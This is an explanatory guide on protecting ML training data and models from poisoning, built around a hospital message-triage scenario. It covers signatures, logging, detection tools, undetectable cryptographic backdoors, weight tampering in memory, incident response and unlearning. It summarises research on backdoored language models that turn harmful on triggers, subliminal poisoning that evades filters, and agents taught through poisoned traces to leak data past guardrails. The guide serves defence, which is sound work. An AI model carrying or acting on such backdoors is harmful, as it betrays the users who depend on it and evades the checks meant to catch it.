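The training program should check the signature immediately before it reads the data. NSA advises aborting the run if the check fails, then auditing the database for changes. The program has to hash the same copy it will train on, since an intruder could otherwise change the data after the check. It also needs its own copy of the public key, stored where people who can write to the snapshot cannot replace it.

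*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2026) describes a check of this kind for a model that identifies vehicles by sound. Changing 48 labels, or 0.5% of the data, made the model mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The 48 recordings made up about a quarter of the trucks in the training data, so the result is weak evidence about larger datasets. With the check in place, the changed labels produced a different root and the program stopped before loading any data.

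Hashing takes about a second for the hospital, but it can take much longer for the largest datasets and models. *Sentry* (2025) runs the hashing on graphics processors and reports speeds orders of magnitude higher than on an ordinary processor.

Suppose the hospital signs its snapshot on the 28th and trains on the 30th. It hasn't yet bought write-once storage, and on the 29th the intruder changes 250 labels in the snapshot from "urgent" to "routine". When the training run starts, the program computes a root that does not match the signed one, and the run stops before any model is trained on the false labels. The group compares the hashes with the signed list, finds the 250 messages and restores their labels from another copy.

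Now suppose that the intruder changes the same 250 labels in the database on the 20th. The snapshot program copies them on the 28th, and the data steward overlooks them and signs the snapshot. On the 30th, every hash matches and the signature is valid, so the model trains on the false labels. The signature shows that the data have not changed since the steward signed them, but not that the labels are correct. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) similarly warns that hashes and signatures on data from outside do not reveal changes made before publication.

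Signing labels earlier would leave the intruder less time to change them. The labelling tool could sign each label as the nurse chooses it, using a key on the nurse's staff card. An intruder with only the database password could not sign the 250 changed labels, so the snapshot program would reject them. NSA recommends that whoever revises data sign the revision. But the hospital would have to manage a key for every nurse, and an intruder who controlled a nurse's computer might still get false labels signed. A nurse can also sign a mistake. To find those errors, someone has to examine the content of the data and test the model.

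### Keep logs out of the administrator's reach

A log should show who changed each record and when, with the record's hash before and after the change. Programs in the pipeline need to add entries, but the pipeline's administrator should not be able to edit or remove them, so a different team should run the system that holds the log. In the October attack on LiteLLM, one of the hijacked accounts deleted the release records.

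The logging program can also link each entry $e_t$ to everything before it:

$$c_t = H(c_{t-1}\,\|\,e_t)$$

Changing an old entry changes every later value of $c$. If the security team copies the latest value to a separate place each evening, an intruder cannot rewrite earlier entries without causing a mismatch with the copy.

Someone still has to read the log. OWASP suggests looking for suspicious changes outside office hours, but that alert would go off constantly at a hospital, where nurses work at night. An alert for many label changes in the same direction would be more useful.

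### Pin and check outside software

Pinning a package means recording its exact version and hash, so the installer rejects anything else. A machine pinned to an older version of LiteLLM would not have installed the malicious ones. But pins need updating, and a team that updates on the day of a release could pin a malicious version. Each of LiteLLM's malicious releases was available for less than two hours, so waiting a week to update would probably have avoided them. Waiting would also leave known vulnerabilities open for that week. The hospital could delay routine updates but let two people approve urgent security fixes sooner.

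The group should also download its starting model once, check the signature and use only the approved copy. The Australian guidance recommends a register of approved model versions and file formats that cannot contain executable code. For datasets that are lists of web addresses, NSA recommends publishing a hash for each item and discarding any download that doesn't match. This would prevent an attacker who bought an expired address from substituting a different image. Hash checking does not work for data newly crawled from the web, because there is no approved original to compare it with.

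### Set terms for suppliers

A contract with a data supplier such as Mercor can require the supplier to sign its deliveries, report any intrusion promptly, and keep a copy of the data for an agreed period, so that customers can check their data after a breach. The Australian guidance also recommends testing outside data on isolated systems before bringing it in.

NSA urges customers to consider requiring suppliers to formally certify that their data and models are free from known compromised data. A supplier that has never looked for poisoned data could honestly certify this, so the certificate is much weaker evidence than signed deliveries. A hospital may not have enough bargaining power to get either from a large developer, and may have to choose a supplier that already signs and documents its models.

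Some suppliers sign their models. NVIDIA signs every model in its NGC Catalog using the OpenSSF format, according to its *Model Signature Verification*. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) reports that the format's developers have also integrated it into Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing models and datasets. Nobody appears to have published a count of signed models on other platforms, so it is hard to say how common signing was by October 2026.

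A bill of materials for AI is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, including datasets, licences and any earlier model it builds on. The Australian guidance tells organisations to require this list or an equivalent. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the G7 countries have also issued guidance on what these lists should contain, and dataset properties are one of its seven groups of information.

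Public documentation still lacks much of the information needed to fill in such a list. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, generated bills of materials from the public pages of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The lists scored an average of 54 out of 100 for completeness, and only 39% named a dataset. Because the researchers made the lists themselves, these figures do not measure how many developers publish their own.

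Even a complete list would not prove what a model was trained on. In an individual draft submitted to the body that sets internet standards, Sharif points out that the two main formats describe a model's history without cryptographic proof, and that current model signing does not cover where the training data came from.

### Delete a patient's message without breaking the checks

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions. The hospital may have to keep a message in a patient's medical file but remove it from the training data. If the group deletes the message from a signed snapshot, the next check fails. If the group signs a new snapshot without the message and keeps no other record, an investigator cannot tell whether the patient asked for the deletion or an intruder made it. The NSA prefers databases that only allow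 additions and accepts that older material may need deleting, but does not describe how to do both.

One solution is a signed deletion record. The group deletes the message, its label and its random number $r_i$, but keeps the hash $h_i$. Two people then sign a record of the snapshot's version, the hash, the date and the reason for deletion, which doesn't need to name the patient. At the next run, the training program uses the stored hash in place of the missing message, so the root still matches. It accepts the gap only with a valid deletion record. Since the random number is gone, nobody can test whether a particular message produced the hash. The privacy officer should still confirm that keeping the hash is lawful, especially if another file connects it to the patient.

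An intruder could poison the model by forging deletion records to remove messages. The group should keep the keys for signing these records outside the pipeline and count deletions by type of message. If 300 patients on blood thinners appear to ask for deletion in the same month, someone should check whether they did.

The hospital cannot erase a single message from write-once storage before the lock expires. It can instead encrypt each message, with its label and random number, under a separate key kept elsewhere. Destroying that key makes the message unreadable in every snapshot and backup. The hospital then has to protect the keys as carefully as the messages, because an intruder who destroyed them would make the dataset unreadable. When the hospital destroys a key, it must also delete any backup copies of that key. The privacy officer should check that the regulator accepts destroying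 the key as erasure.

Old snapshots contain patients' messages, and logs show when individual nurses were working. Keeping either forever would increase the damage from a theft, but deleting snapshots after a month could leave the hospital with no clean copy when it discovers an old intrusion. The SolarWinds attack went unnoticed for about nine months, so the hospital might keep daily snapshots for five weeks and monthly ones for a year. It could keep signed roots and deletion records longer because they contain no messages. Logs can use staff codes and message hashes instead of names and text, and should have their own deletion date.

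A patient might also want proof that later training runs left the message out. The signed snapshot shows what data the hospital intended to use, but not what the training program did with it. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes checking samples of a training run for evidence that it did or did not use a given piece of data. The method is still research, and it would not remove the message's influence from models the hospital had already trained.

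### When an attacker changes the model in memory

A server runs a model by copying its weights from a file into memory. Someone who changes the copy in memory leaves the file and its signature intact. Researchers at Eclypsium, a hardware security company, demonstrated a remote attack that changed a model's weights in the memory of an Nvidia system, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News in October 2026. The attack took less than a minute. In one test, the altered system told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

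The attacker generally needs network access to either the server's data processing unit, a chip that helps run data centres, or its baseboard management controller, a small computer that lets administrators manage the server remotely. Certain security settings also have to be off. An attacker who gets into the data processing unit can read and change the server's memory.

Eclypsium sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the danger it describes. Nvidia said the industry already knew about the findings, and that strong memory protections can block the attack. But two independent hardware experts who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities in management controller software, and nine working attacks that the company's own researchers developed.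 University of Toronto researchers found that changing a single bit of a weight in a graphics processor's memory could drastically reduce a model's accuracy. These results make the attack plausible, but they are not evidence that anyone has used it on a live service.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly comparing running models with reference hashes, ideally through a hardware channel, because a compromised server could return the expected hash without computing it. This is much harder during training, when the weights change constantly and there is no fixed reference hash.

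A hospital that rents its servers depends on the provider for most of this protection. It can ask the provider whether the memory protections are enabled and whether the management controllers are on a separate network. It can also reload the model regularly from a verified file, which removes any altered weights from memory until the attacker changes them again.

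## Checking the data and the model for poison

The intruder planted false labels before the hospital group's snapshot was signed, so the signature did not reveal them. Finding labels like these requires examining the records or testing the model trained on them. Checking the data can stop a training run before it starts and identify the records at fault. Testing the model happens later and reveals less about the cause, but it may be the only option when the supplier of a starting model keeps its training data private.

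### Looking for unusual records

Many automatic tests look for records that differ from others with the same label. They compare internal representations, which are the lists of numbers a model computes from each input before it produces an answer. Inputs that the model treats alike have similar lists.

A test called spectral signatures relies on poisoned records sharing an unusual direction in these representations. Suppose an intruder adds the same odd phrase to 250 messages and marks them all "routine". A model trained on the data learns to react to the phrase, which shifts the representations of those 250 messages in the same way. The test takes every message marked routine, subtracts the average representation $\bar r$ from the message's own representation $r_i$, and finds the direction $v$ in which the results vary most. It then gives each message a score:

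$$s_i = \big((r_i-\bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender removes the messages with the highest scores and trains again.

Rare poison may be too weak to determine $v$. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the messages has shifted by a distance $d$, the shift adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d^2$ to the variance in that direction. If 80,000 of the hospital's messages are routine, the 250 poisoned messages make up about 0.3% of them, and the shift would have to be roughly 18 times the ordinary spread to stand out. A later test, SPECTRE, first rescales the data so that ordinary variation is about the same in every direction, which makes smaller shifts easier to detect.

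Other tests flag a record if its label disagrees with the labels of the most similar records. The intruder changed the labels on 250 of the 400 messages about bleeding, so most of the messages most similar to a correctly labelled one would have false labels. The test would therefore tend to flag the 150 correct ones.

People can miss poison too. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 48 professional annotators overlooked more than 86% of poisoned images that had slightly altered content and correct labels. False labels are easier to spot. A nurse who reads a report of bleeding marked "routine" will probably object, but first has to come across one. A random sample of 1,000 of the hospital's messages has about an 8% chance of including none of the 250 with false labels. If the nurse instead rechecks five random messages from patients on blood thinners who report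 bleeding, the chance of finding no false label is below 1%. The hospital could list the kinds of message for which a wrong label would be most dangerous and recheck a few of each before every run.

### Comparing records with a small verified set

A defender who has already confirmed a few poisoned records can search for others like them. SAGE does this with images. Han and colleagues first trained a program on a separate collection of images to place similar ones close together. They then gave it 22 verified images from the dataset under attack: two clean ones from each of ten classes and two poisoned ones. For every other image $i$, the program computes its similarity $s_{ij}$ to each verified image $j$ and takes a weighted average:

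$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

Here $g_j$ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, and $\tau$ sets how much the closest matches count. The program removes the image if the result is at least 0.5. The 22 images are too few to train a reliable classifier, so the program does not train on them.

When tested against three attacks that needed no trigger, SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. These attacks succeeded in 15% to 100% of trials before cleaning, depending on the method and strength, and in at most 5% afterwards. Between 35% and 51% of the images that SAGE removed were clean, but it removed at most 2% of the dataset, so it discarded little clean data.

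SAGE did less well in other tests. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, though this still cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. Against four backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, it lowered the success rate from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%, which might still be enough for an attacker who can try a trigger repeatedly.

SAGE also needs two confirmed poisoned records, so it is most useful once an investigation has found some. When Han and colleagues picked its clean examples at random instead of evenly across the classes, SAGE removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200. They tested only images with correct labels. The hospital's false records differ from good ones in their labels, not their text, so the hospital would have to adapt the comparison to include labels.

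### Why a good detector finds mostly clean records

Suppose the hospital has a detector that catches 95% of poisoned messages and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. If $\pi$ is the share of poisoned records, $t$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then the share of flagged records that are actually poisoned is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

The table applies this to the hospital and to a developer with a billion documents, each with 250 poisoned records.

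| | Hospital | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 100,000 | 1 billion |
| Records flagged | about 1,235 | about 10 million |
| Poisoned records among those flagged | 237 or 238 | 237 or 238 |
| Share of flagged records that are poisoned | 19% | 0.0024% |
| Poisoned records missed | 12 or 13 | 12 or 13 |
| Time to review the flagged records at one a minute | 21 hours | about 93 working years |

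At the hospital, two nurses could review the flagged messages in a day and a half. They would find false labels on about one in five and soon notice that the false labels concerned bleeding. The developer's reviewers would read about 42,000 documents for each poisoned one they found.

The hospital could also notice a problem from the total number of flagged records. Clean data would produce about 1,000 flags, with random variation of around 30, so 1,235 would stand out if the false-alarm rate were stable from month to month. A billion clean documents would produce about 10 million flags, give or take 3,000, so another 235 would be too few to notice.

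The developer could discard everything the filter flags. That would lose 1% of the clean data and leave 12 or 13 poisoned documents, probably too few to create the backdoors in the experiments described earlier. But an attacker who expected the filter could plant 5,000 documents so that 250 got through. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that an attacker would need to plant 250,000 documents to get 250 past a filter that catches 99.9% of poison. They estimate that those 250,000 documents would be about 0.0003% of the training text for a model with 5 trillion weights.

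Discarding flagged records may also remove some of the clean messages that are most important for training the hospital's model. Messages about rare emergencies are unusual, so an outlier test flags them too.

### Filters that missed the poison

The 95% detection rate in this example is generous. Boisvert and colleagues tested four guardrail models (language models trained to flag unsafe content) on the poisoned traces they had used to teach agents to leak data. The table shows how many poisoned traces each model caught and how many clean ones it flagged.

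| Guardrail model | Web, poisoned | Web, clean | Customer service, poisoned | Customer service, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.11% | 0.06% | 0% | 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.19% | 0.62% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.99% | 0.80% | 0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.46% | 9.32% | 7.8% | 51.8% |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged more than half of the clean customer service traces because they contained addresses and card numbers, which an agent in that job has to handle. Such an agent also normally sends customer data to a server. The guardrails would have needed information identifying the wrong server, which the text of a single step does not contain.

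AprielGuard did better on web traces that contained the attacker's hidden instructions, catching 69.3% of them without flagging any clean traces. It still missed more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned traces, and a backdoor began to work with 225 poisoned traces in the researchers' other web tests.

These guardrails were general-purpose tools, and a filter built for the attack might do better. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested this. The researchers told one language model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to ordinary prompts. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or showed any detectable liking for it, which left answers like "59°" for a temperature conversion. Other models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour the target. GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom in about half of its answers to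 questions about its favourite things, even after the researchers randomly removed a tenth of the data.

The attack survived 11 defences that work on the data. A language model given the target and an exact description of how the attack worked caught at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. Rewriting every answer with another model weakened the effect in most cases but did not remove it. After spectral signatures had filtered the data, the attack still succeeded 36% to 78% of the time, depending on the target. Even a classifier trained on real examples of the poison stopped only one of the four attacks tried. Two of the filters caught every poisoned example in an older attack that used an odd trigger word, so these failures were not simply due to bad filters.

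This attack does not suit the hospital's intruder. In most tests the whole dataset was poisoned, and the effect depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number, so 250 among 100,000 would probably do very little. The attack is a more realistic threat to a company that buys an entire fine-tuning set from a supplier or generates one with a model it doesn't fully trust. The researchers planted preferences and did not test whether the method could teach a complex skill. They also did not formally test whether human reviewers could see the pattern.

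### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

An organisation normally tests a model on examples that it kept out of training. If none of those examples contains the trigger, a backdoored model can score as well as a clean one. A larger test set helps only if it happens to include the trigger. A trigger can be something ordinary. According to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), researchers have trained models to turn harmful when the current year appears in their instructions, and such models pass standard safety tests.

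The hospital's intruder used no trigger, so a test could expose the fault. But if the group takes its test messages from the same store, about 62.5% of those about bleeding will also have false labels. A model that wrongly calls all these messages routine would then score about 62.5% on them, while a model that classifies them all correctly would score about 37.5%. The group needs a separate test set that nurses have labelled independently, with enough messages of each dangerous kind to report a score for each.

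### Searching a finished model

One way to find an unknown trigger is to search for an input that would act like one. For the hospital's model, a program could look for a short phrase $t$ that makes urgent messages $x_i$ come out as routine:

$$\min_t\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_w(x_i\oplus t),\,\text{routine}\big)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means adding the phrase to the message. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{15}$ phrases of three tokens, so the program cannot try them all. It chooses which phrases to try by using the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would alter the answer. If one short phrase changes almost every answer, the model may have a backdoor. The search is harder for a chatbot, because the defender doesn't know what the malicious answer would be.

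Another approach is to inspect the model's weights without running it. Researchers train many clean and many backdoored models, then train a detector to tell their weights apart. The check is fast, but training the detector requires a set of similar models, each known to be clean or backdoored.

In the final report on TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, Reese and colleagues describe tests of both approaches on models that the competing teams had not seen. Weight inspection did best on small models and was much less effective on large ones. Trigger search was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models, but it took much more computation. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team.

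On the official test for language models, four teams' best detectors had a ROC-AUC of 1.0. ROC-AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The triggers in that test worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to 0.5, though 12 models are too few for a precise estimate. In an earlier round with question-answering models, weaker backdoors reduced the detectors' ROC-AUC by a median of less than 0.05.

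Checks for poison can also flag clean models, because models can learn accidental shortcuts, such as connecting cows with grass, that behave much like planted triggers. The hospital's model might call almost any message routine if it contains the words "question about my bill", because most messages with those words are routine. A trigger search would find the phrase, and someone would have to work out whether an attacker had planted it. The hospital should probably fix the shortcut even if nobody had.

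The evaluators also tested linear probes, which look for a direction in a model's internal representations that separates triggered inputs from others. On backdoored language models, the best probe for each trigger averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.935. The average was 0.998 when the model had learned to give the malicious response straight after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later. But the evaluators needed examples of the trigger to build the probes, so these results do not show that a probe can find an unknown backdoor. The programme did not cover language models with more than 7 billion parameters or methods for finding poisoned data.

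Some newer scanners look for triggers that are not known in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes one from Microsoft that relies on models memorising their poisoned examples. It gets the model to reproduce pieces of its training data, looks for recurring strings, and ranks them by their effect on the model. It detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with fixed malicious responses (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, though with so few clean models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, and it does not guarantee detection.

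A scan can also hint at a backdoor without proving it exists. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produced phrases such as "you are now deployed" for a model whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment", but none of the phrases set off the backdoor. They would help an investigator narrow the search, but someone who only tried the phrases would have wrongly cleared the model.

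Searching the model for components that serve only the backdoor may not work either. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied backdoors that make a model switch language. Depending on the model, three to six of the ten internal components most involved in processing the trigger were also among the ten most involved in choosing the output language. The backdoor seems to reuse parts that the model needs anyway, though the researchers hope defenders can use this overlap.

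### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners will not find every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that an attacker who controls training can plant some that no efficient test can detect, if certain problems in cryptography are as hard as experts believe. "Efficient" here means that the test's running time does not grow explosively with the size of the problem. For every such test $T$, the difference

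$$\big|\Pr[T(\text{clean model})=\text{alarm}]-\Pr[T(\text{backdoored model})=\text{alarm}]\big|$$

is negligible, so the test does essentially no better than guessing.

In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company makes the model check each application for a digital signature, which the company can hide in minor details such as the last digits of the amount requested. If the signature is valid, the model approves the loan. Without the company's private key, the bank can't forge a signature, so it can't find an application on which this model and a clean one would differ.

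This construction works for any classifier but assumes that the bank can only submit applications and read the answers. Someone who opened the model might notice the signature check. For some simple models, Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result that holds even if the bank can inspect every weight and all the training data. There, the attacker uses the correct data and training method but tampers with the random numbers that training starts from. They did not prove this for large language models.

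The hospital's intruder has much less control than these assumptions require. Someone who can only edit messages and labels doesn't choose the training program or its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues say that data poisoning would probably be detectable, because of tests like spectral signatures.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more formal reply. If an attacker teaches a model a secret rule for recognising triggers using only labelled examples, then ordinary training has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could learn it in the same way, so the attacker cannot use this method to teach a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

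Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this argument. Each input was a list of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the backdoored models applied it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models learned it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, neither the backdoored models nor the defenders' models did better than chance.

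This offers limited reassurance because the defender needs examples of inputs that contain the trigger and usually has none. Kaneko partly addresses this with an existing trigger-search method, which supplied good enough examples when the trigger combined up to eight phrases, but most attempts failed with ten. The search was also given the malicious response to look for. The proof covers working out the trigger rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists, and it excludes attackers who alter the weights or the randomness of training.

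The hospital should therefore worry more about an undetectable backdoor from the supplier of its starting model than from its intruder, because the supplier controls training and could alter the weights directly. Kaneko notes that researchers have already built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of model behind most language models. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a customer could provide the random numbers for training and demand proof that the supplier ran it correctly. This takes far more computation than ordinary training, and a hospital is unlikely to get such a proof from a large developer.

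### What a clean result means

A clean result lowers the probability of a backdoor by an amount that depends on how many backdoors the test would miss. Using the same symbols as before, but with $\pi$ now standing for the probability before the test that the model has a backdoor, the probability after a clean result is

$$\frac{\pi(1-t)}{\pi(1-t)+(1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

Suppose that, after an intrusion, the hospital thinks there is a 10% chance someone has planted a backdoor. If a scanner catches 88% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm, a clean scan lowers the chance to about 1.3%. But the 88% figure comes from tests on backdoors with fixed triggers and fixed responses. If half of the backdoors an attacker might use are of kinds the scanner can't detect, a clean scan lowers the chance only to about 6%. A test that looks for different signs might then help, but running the same scanner again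 would not.

The hospital can therefore conclude that it probably has no backdoor of the kinds its tests are good at finding, but not that the data or the model is free of poison. A useful record would name the scanner, the kinds of trigger it covers and its known miss rate, and list the groups of messages that nurses rechecked. If the records include five messages about bleeding and the nurses agreed with all five labels, the hospital has good evidence against the attack it suffered, but almost none about whether a phrase is hidden in messages that nobody reread.

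## Responding when an intruder may have reached the training data

The response has to cover the models as well as the servers, because a model that has learned from altered records remains affected after responders remove the attacker and restore the servers.

Suppose the intruder changed the 250 labels on 20 October 2026, the hospital's October run used them to train the model, and the group released the model on 2 November. On Tuesday 10 November, the security team confirms that someone outside the hospital has been changing labels with the labelling tool's password.

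### Contain the intrusion and keep the evidence

The team first disables the password, ends any open sessions and revokes every other credential the intruder could have read. It then closes the route the intruder first used to get in and rebuilds the affected machines, as Hugging Face did in July.

Rebuilding a machine erases much of the evidence on it, so the team should first copy its memory, disks and logs. The team should also copy the message store before anyone restores the labels from a backup, because investigators need the false labels to work out what the October model learned. It should also keep that model's weights, and the scripts and settings from its training run.

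These copies contain patients' health data, so few people should have access to them, and the privacy officer should set a date for deleting them.

### Stop training and check on patients

The group suspends the next training run, due on 30 November, along with automatic releases and any program that turns nurses' corrections into training data.

The hospital should also stop using the October model while it investigates. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, an EU training module, suggests reverting to a safe fallback model when a system behaves abnormally. The hospital could go back to an older model or have nurses sort the messages by hand for a few days. Either would likely do much less harm than leaving a bleeding patient at the bottom of the queue, so even a modest suspicion justifies switching.

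Nurses then need to reread the messages the October model has already sorted. Bleeding patients on blood thinners send 400 messages a month, so about 100 would have arrived between 2 and 10 November, and some of those patients may still be waiting. This is the most urgent part of the response, and a doctor or senior nurse should lead it. A security team working alone could easily miss it, because the intruder never touched these messages.

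### Work out which models are suspect

The period of possible access starts when the intruder could first have got in, which may be well before the first suspicious login. The hospital's logs show that login on 18 October. But the contractor could open the error log containing the password from 3 September, and the intruder might have deleted earlier entries from the access log. The group should use 3 September unless a log that the intruder couldn't edit shows that nobody misused the password before October.

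The period in which the intruder could write to the store ends on 10 November, provided the team has revoked every credential. A false label from 20 October stays in the store until someone corrects it, so a model trained on 30 November would still learn from it. Every model trained since 3 September is suspect until the group has checked its data.

The list must also include models built from other models. If the children's clinic has adapted the October model for its own use, its version may have inherited the fault. If each monthly run starts from the previous month's weights instead of the supplier's model, every model after the poisoned one is built from it. Models from before 3 September also belong on the list if the intruder could have replaced their saved weights.

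### Compare snapshots and decide for each model

The hospital keeps daily snapshots for five weeks, so on 10 November they go back to 6 October. The snapshots from before and after 20 October differ in 262 labels. Twelve of these changes match corrections that two people approved. The other 250 all went from urgent to routine, and all concern bleeding.

September is harder to check because the group has only the monthly snapshot from the 28th. If the intruder changed a label before then, the snapshot contains the false version. Comparison also can't reveal a label that was false from the start, such as one the intruder entered under a nurse's name. Nurses have to reread messages of the most dangerous kinds to find these labels.

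| Model | What the group knows | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| August | Trained before 3 September, and its file matches a hash stored elsewhere | Roll back to it for now |
| September | Trained during the period of possible access, with no sign of altered labels so far | Keep it out of use until nurses have reread the riskiest messages |
| October | Trained on 250 false labels | Withdraw it and retrain on corrected labels |
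| Children's clinic version | Built from the October model's weights | Withdraw it and rebuild it from the retrained model |

Rolling back to the August model has risks too, because it was trained before a clinic opened in September and a guideline changed in October. Nurses should watch for mistakes in those areas until the new model is ready.

### When retraining is worth the cost

The October model is an easy case because the group has found the false labels. Often an organisation knows only that an intruder could have changed the data. Suppose retraining costs $C$ = 40,000 euros, leaving a poisoned model in use would cost $L$ = 2 million, and $p$ is the probability that the model is poisoned. If retraining is certain to fix the problem, it pays when

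$$pL > C,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{40{,}000}{2{,}000{,}000} = 2\%$$

With a 10% chance of poisoning, the expected loss from keeping the model is 200,000 euros, five times the cost of retraining.

A clean scan may change the decision, depending on which kinds of backdoor the scanner can detect. In the earlier example, it lowered the chance of a backdoor from 10% to about 1.3%. The expected loss would then be 26,000 euros, and the group could keep the model. But if half of the possible backdoors are of kinds the scanner can't detect, the chance falls only to about 6%. The expected loss is then about 120,000 euros, and the group should still retrain.

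Retraining might also fail, because some poison may remain in the data. If $r$ is the chance that retraining removes the fault, the threshold becomes $C/(rL)$, or 4% when $r$ is one half. Someone who suspects poison but hasn't looked for it should therefore check the data before paying for another training run.

The figure for $L$ is a guess, and in a hospital it includes injuries that many people would refuse to price. If the true figure were 500,000 euros, the threshold would be 8%. The group could try several values of $L$ and see whether the decision changes. It could also choose a lower threshold for any model that affects patients.

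Retraining is harder to justify for a company that trains large models from scratch. If repeating a run costs 40 million euros and the chance of poisoning is 10%, the harm from poisoning would have to exceed 400 million euros for retraining to be worth the cost. Such a company has a strong reason to look for ways to identify the poisoned records and remove their influence without starting again.

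### Tracing a bad output back to the records

*Poison Forensics* (Shan et al., 2022) presents a method that starts from one confirmed error. At the hospital, this could be a report of bleeding that the model ranked as routine. The method groups the training records by how they change the model's weights, then estimates what the model would do without one of the groups. If the model would be just as confident in the wrong answer, the method clears that group of suspicion. It repeats this with the remaining records until it can't clear any more.

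In tests on image and malware classifiers, more than 98% of the records the method flagged were poisoned, and it found more than 96% of the poisoned records. At that rate, it would find about 240 of the hospital's 250 false labels. But the tests did not include large language models, and the hospital would have to test the method on its own model before relying on it.

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing each record separately. Let $z$ be a training record and let $z_{\text{bad}}$ be the troublesome message together with the model's wrong answer. If $n$ is the number of training records, then removing $z$ changes the error on $z_{\text{bad}}$ by approximately

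$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\ell(z_{\text{bad}})^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z)$$

Here $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient, which shows how the error changes as each weight changes, and $H$ describes how the average training error curves around the current weights. A large positive value means the model would be less likely to give the wrong answer if it had not been trained on $z$. The formula works well for simple models but is only a rough guide for large ones, where $H$ is too big to compute exactly. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions to find poisoned records and then unlearn them, and *UTrace* (2024) applies traceback to models that several parties train together, like the one shared by the five hospital groups.

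All of these methods need an example of the bad behaviour. In the hospital case, a nurse's complaint would supply one, because the attack had no trigger. If the intruder had planted a backdoor, the hospital's staff might never see it work. Traceback also needs the exact data that the model trained on, which is another reason to copy the store before restoring it.

### Unlearning

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain records had never been in its training data. Researchers developed it mainly so that companies could honour requests to delete personal data. One method simply continues training on the remaining records. Another reverses the training step for each unwanted record $z$:

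$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\nabla\ell(z)$$

The plus sign, where ordinary training would have a minus sign, makes the model worse at reproducing $z$. As before, $\eta$ is the learning rate.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions. They gave each method the exact list of poisoned records and let it use up to 10% of the computation of the original training. None removed every kind of poison.

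In one test, 1,250 poisoned images among 50,000 cut a classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Further training on the clean images raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% of a model retrained without the poison. But this method usually failed when the attack targeted chosen images instead of overall accuracy. Reversing the training steps cut the classifier's accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

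The usual check on unlearning can miss such failures. Developers often use membership inference, which looks for signs that a model trained on the deleted records, and most of the eight methods appeared to work by that test. Pawelczyk and colleagues designed a stricter one. They added faint random noise to some images before training and found that the model still responded to that particular noise after unlearning. A hospital that buys an unlearning service should therefore ask how the supplier tests it.

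The researchers suggest two reasons for the failures. Poisoned records seem to move the weights further than ordinary ones, so undoing the change takes more steps. They also seem to move the weights in directions that clean data barely affects. In the simple model with one weight per phrase, for example, clean messages never adjust the weight of the attacker's phrase. The researchers confirmed both ideas only on simple models, so the explanation is less certain for large ones.

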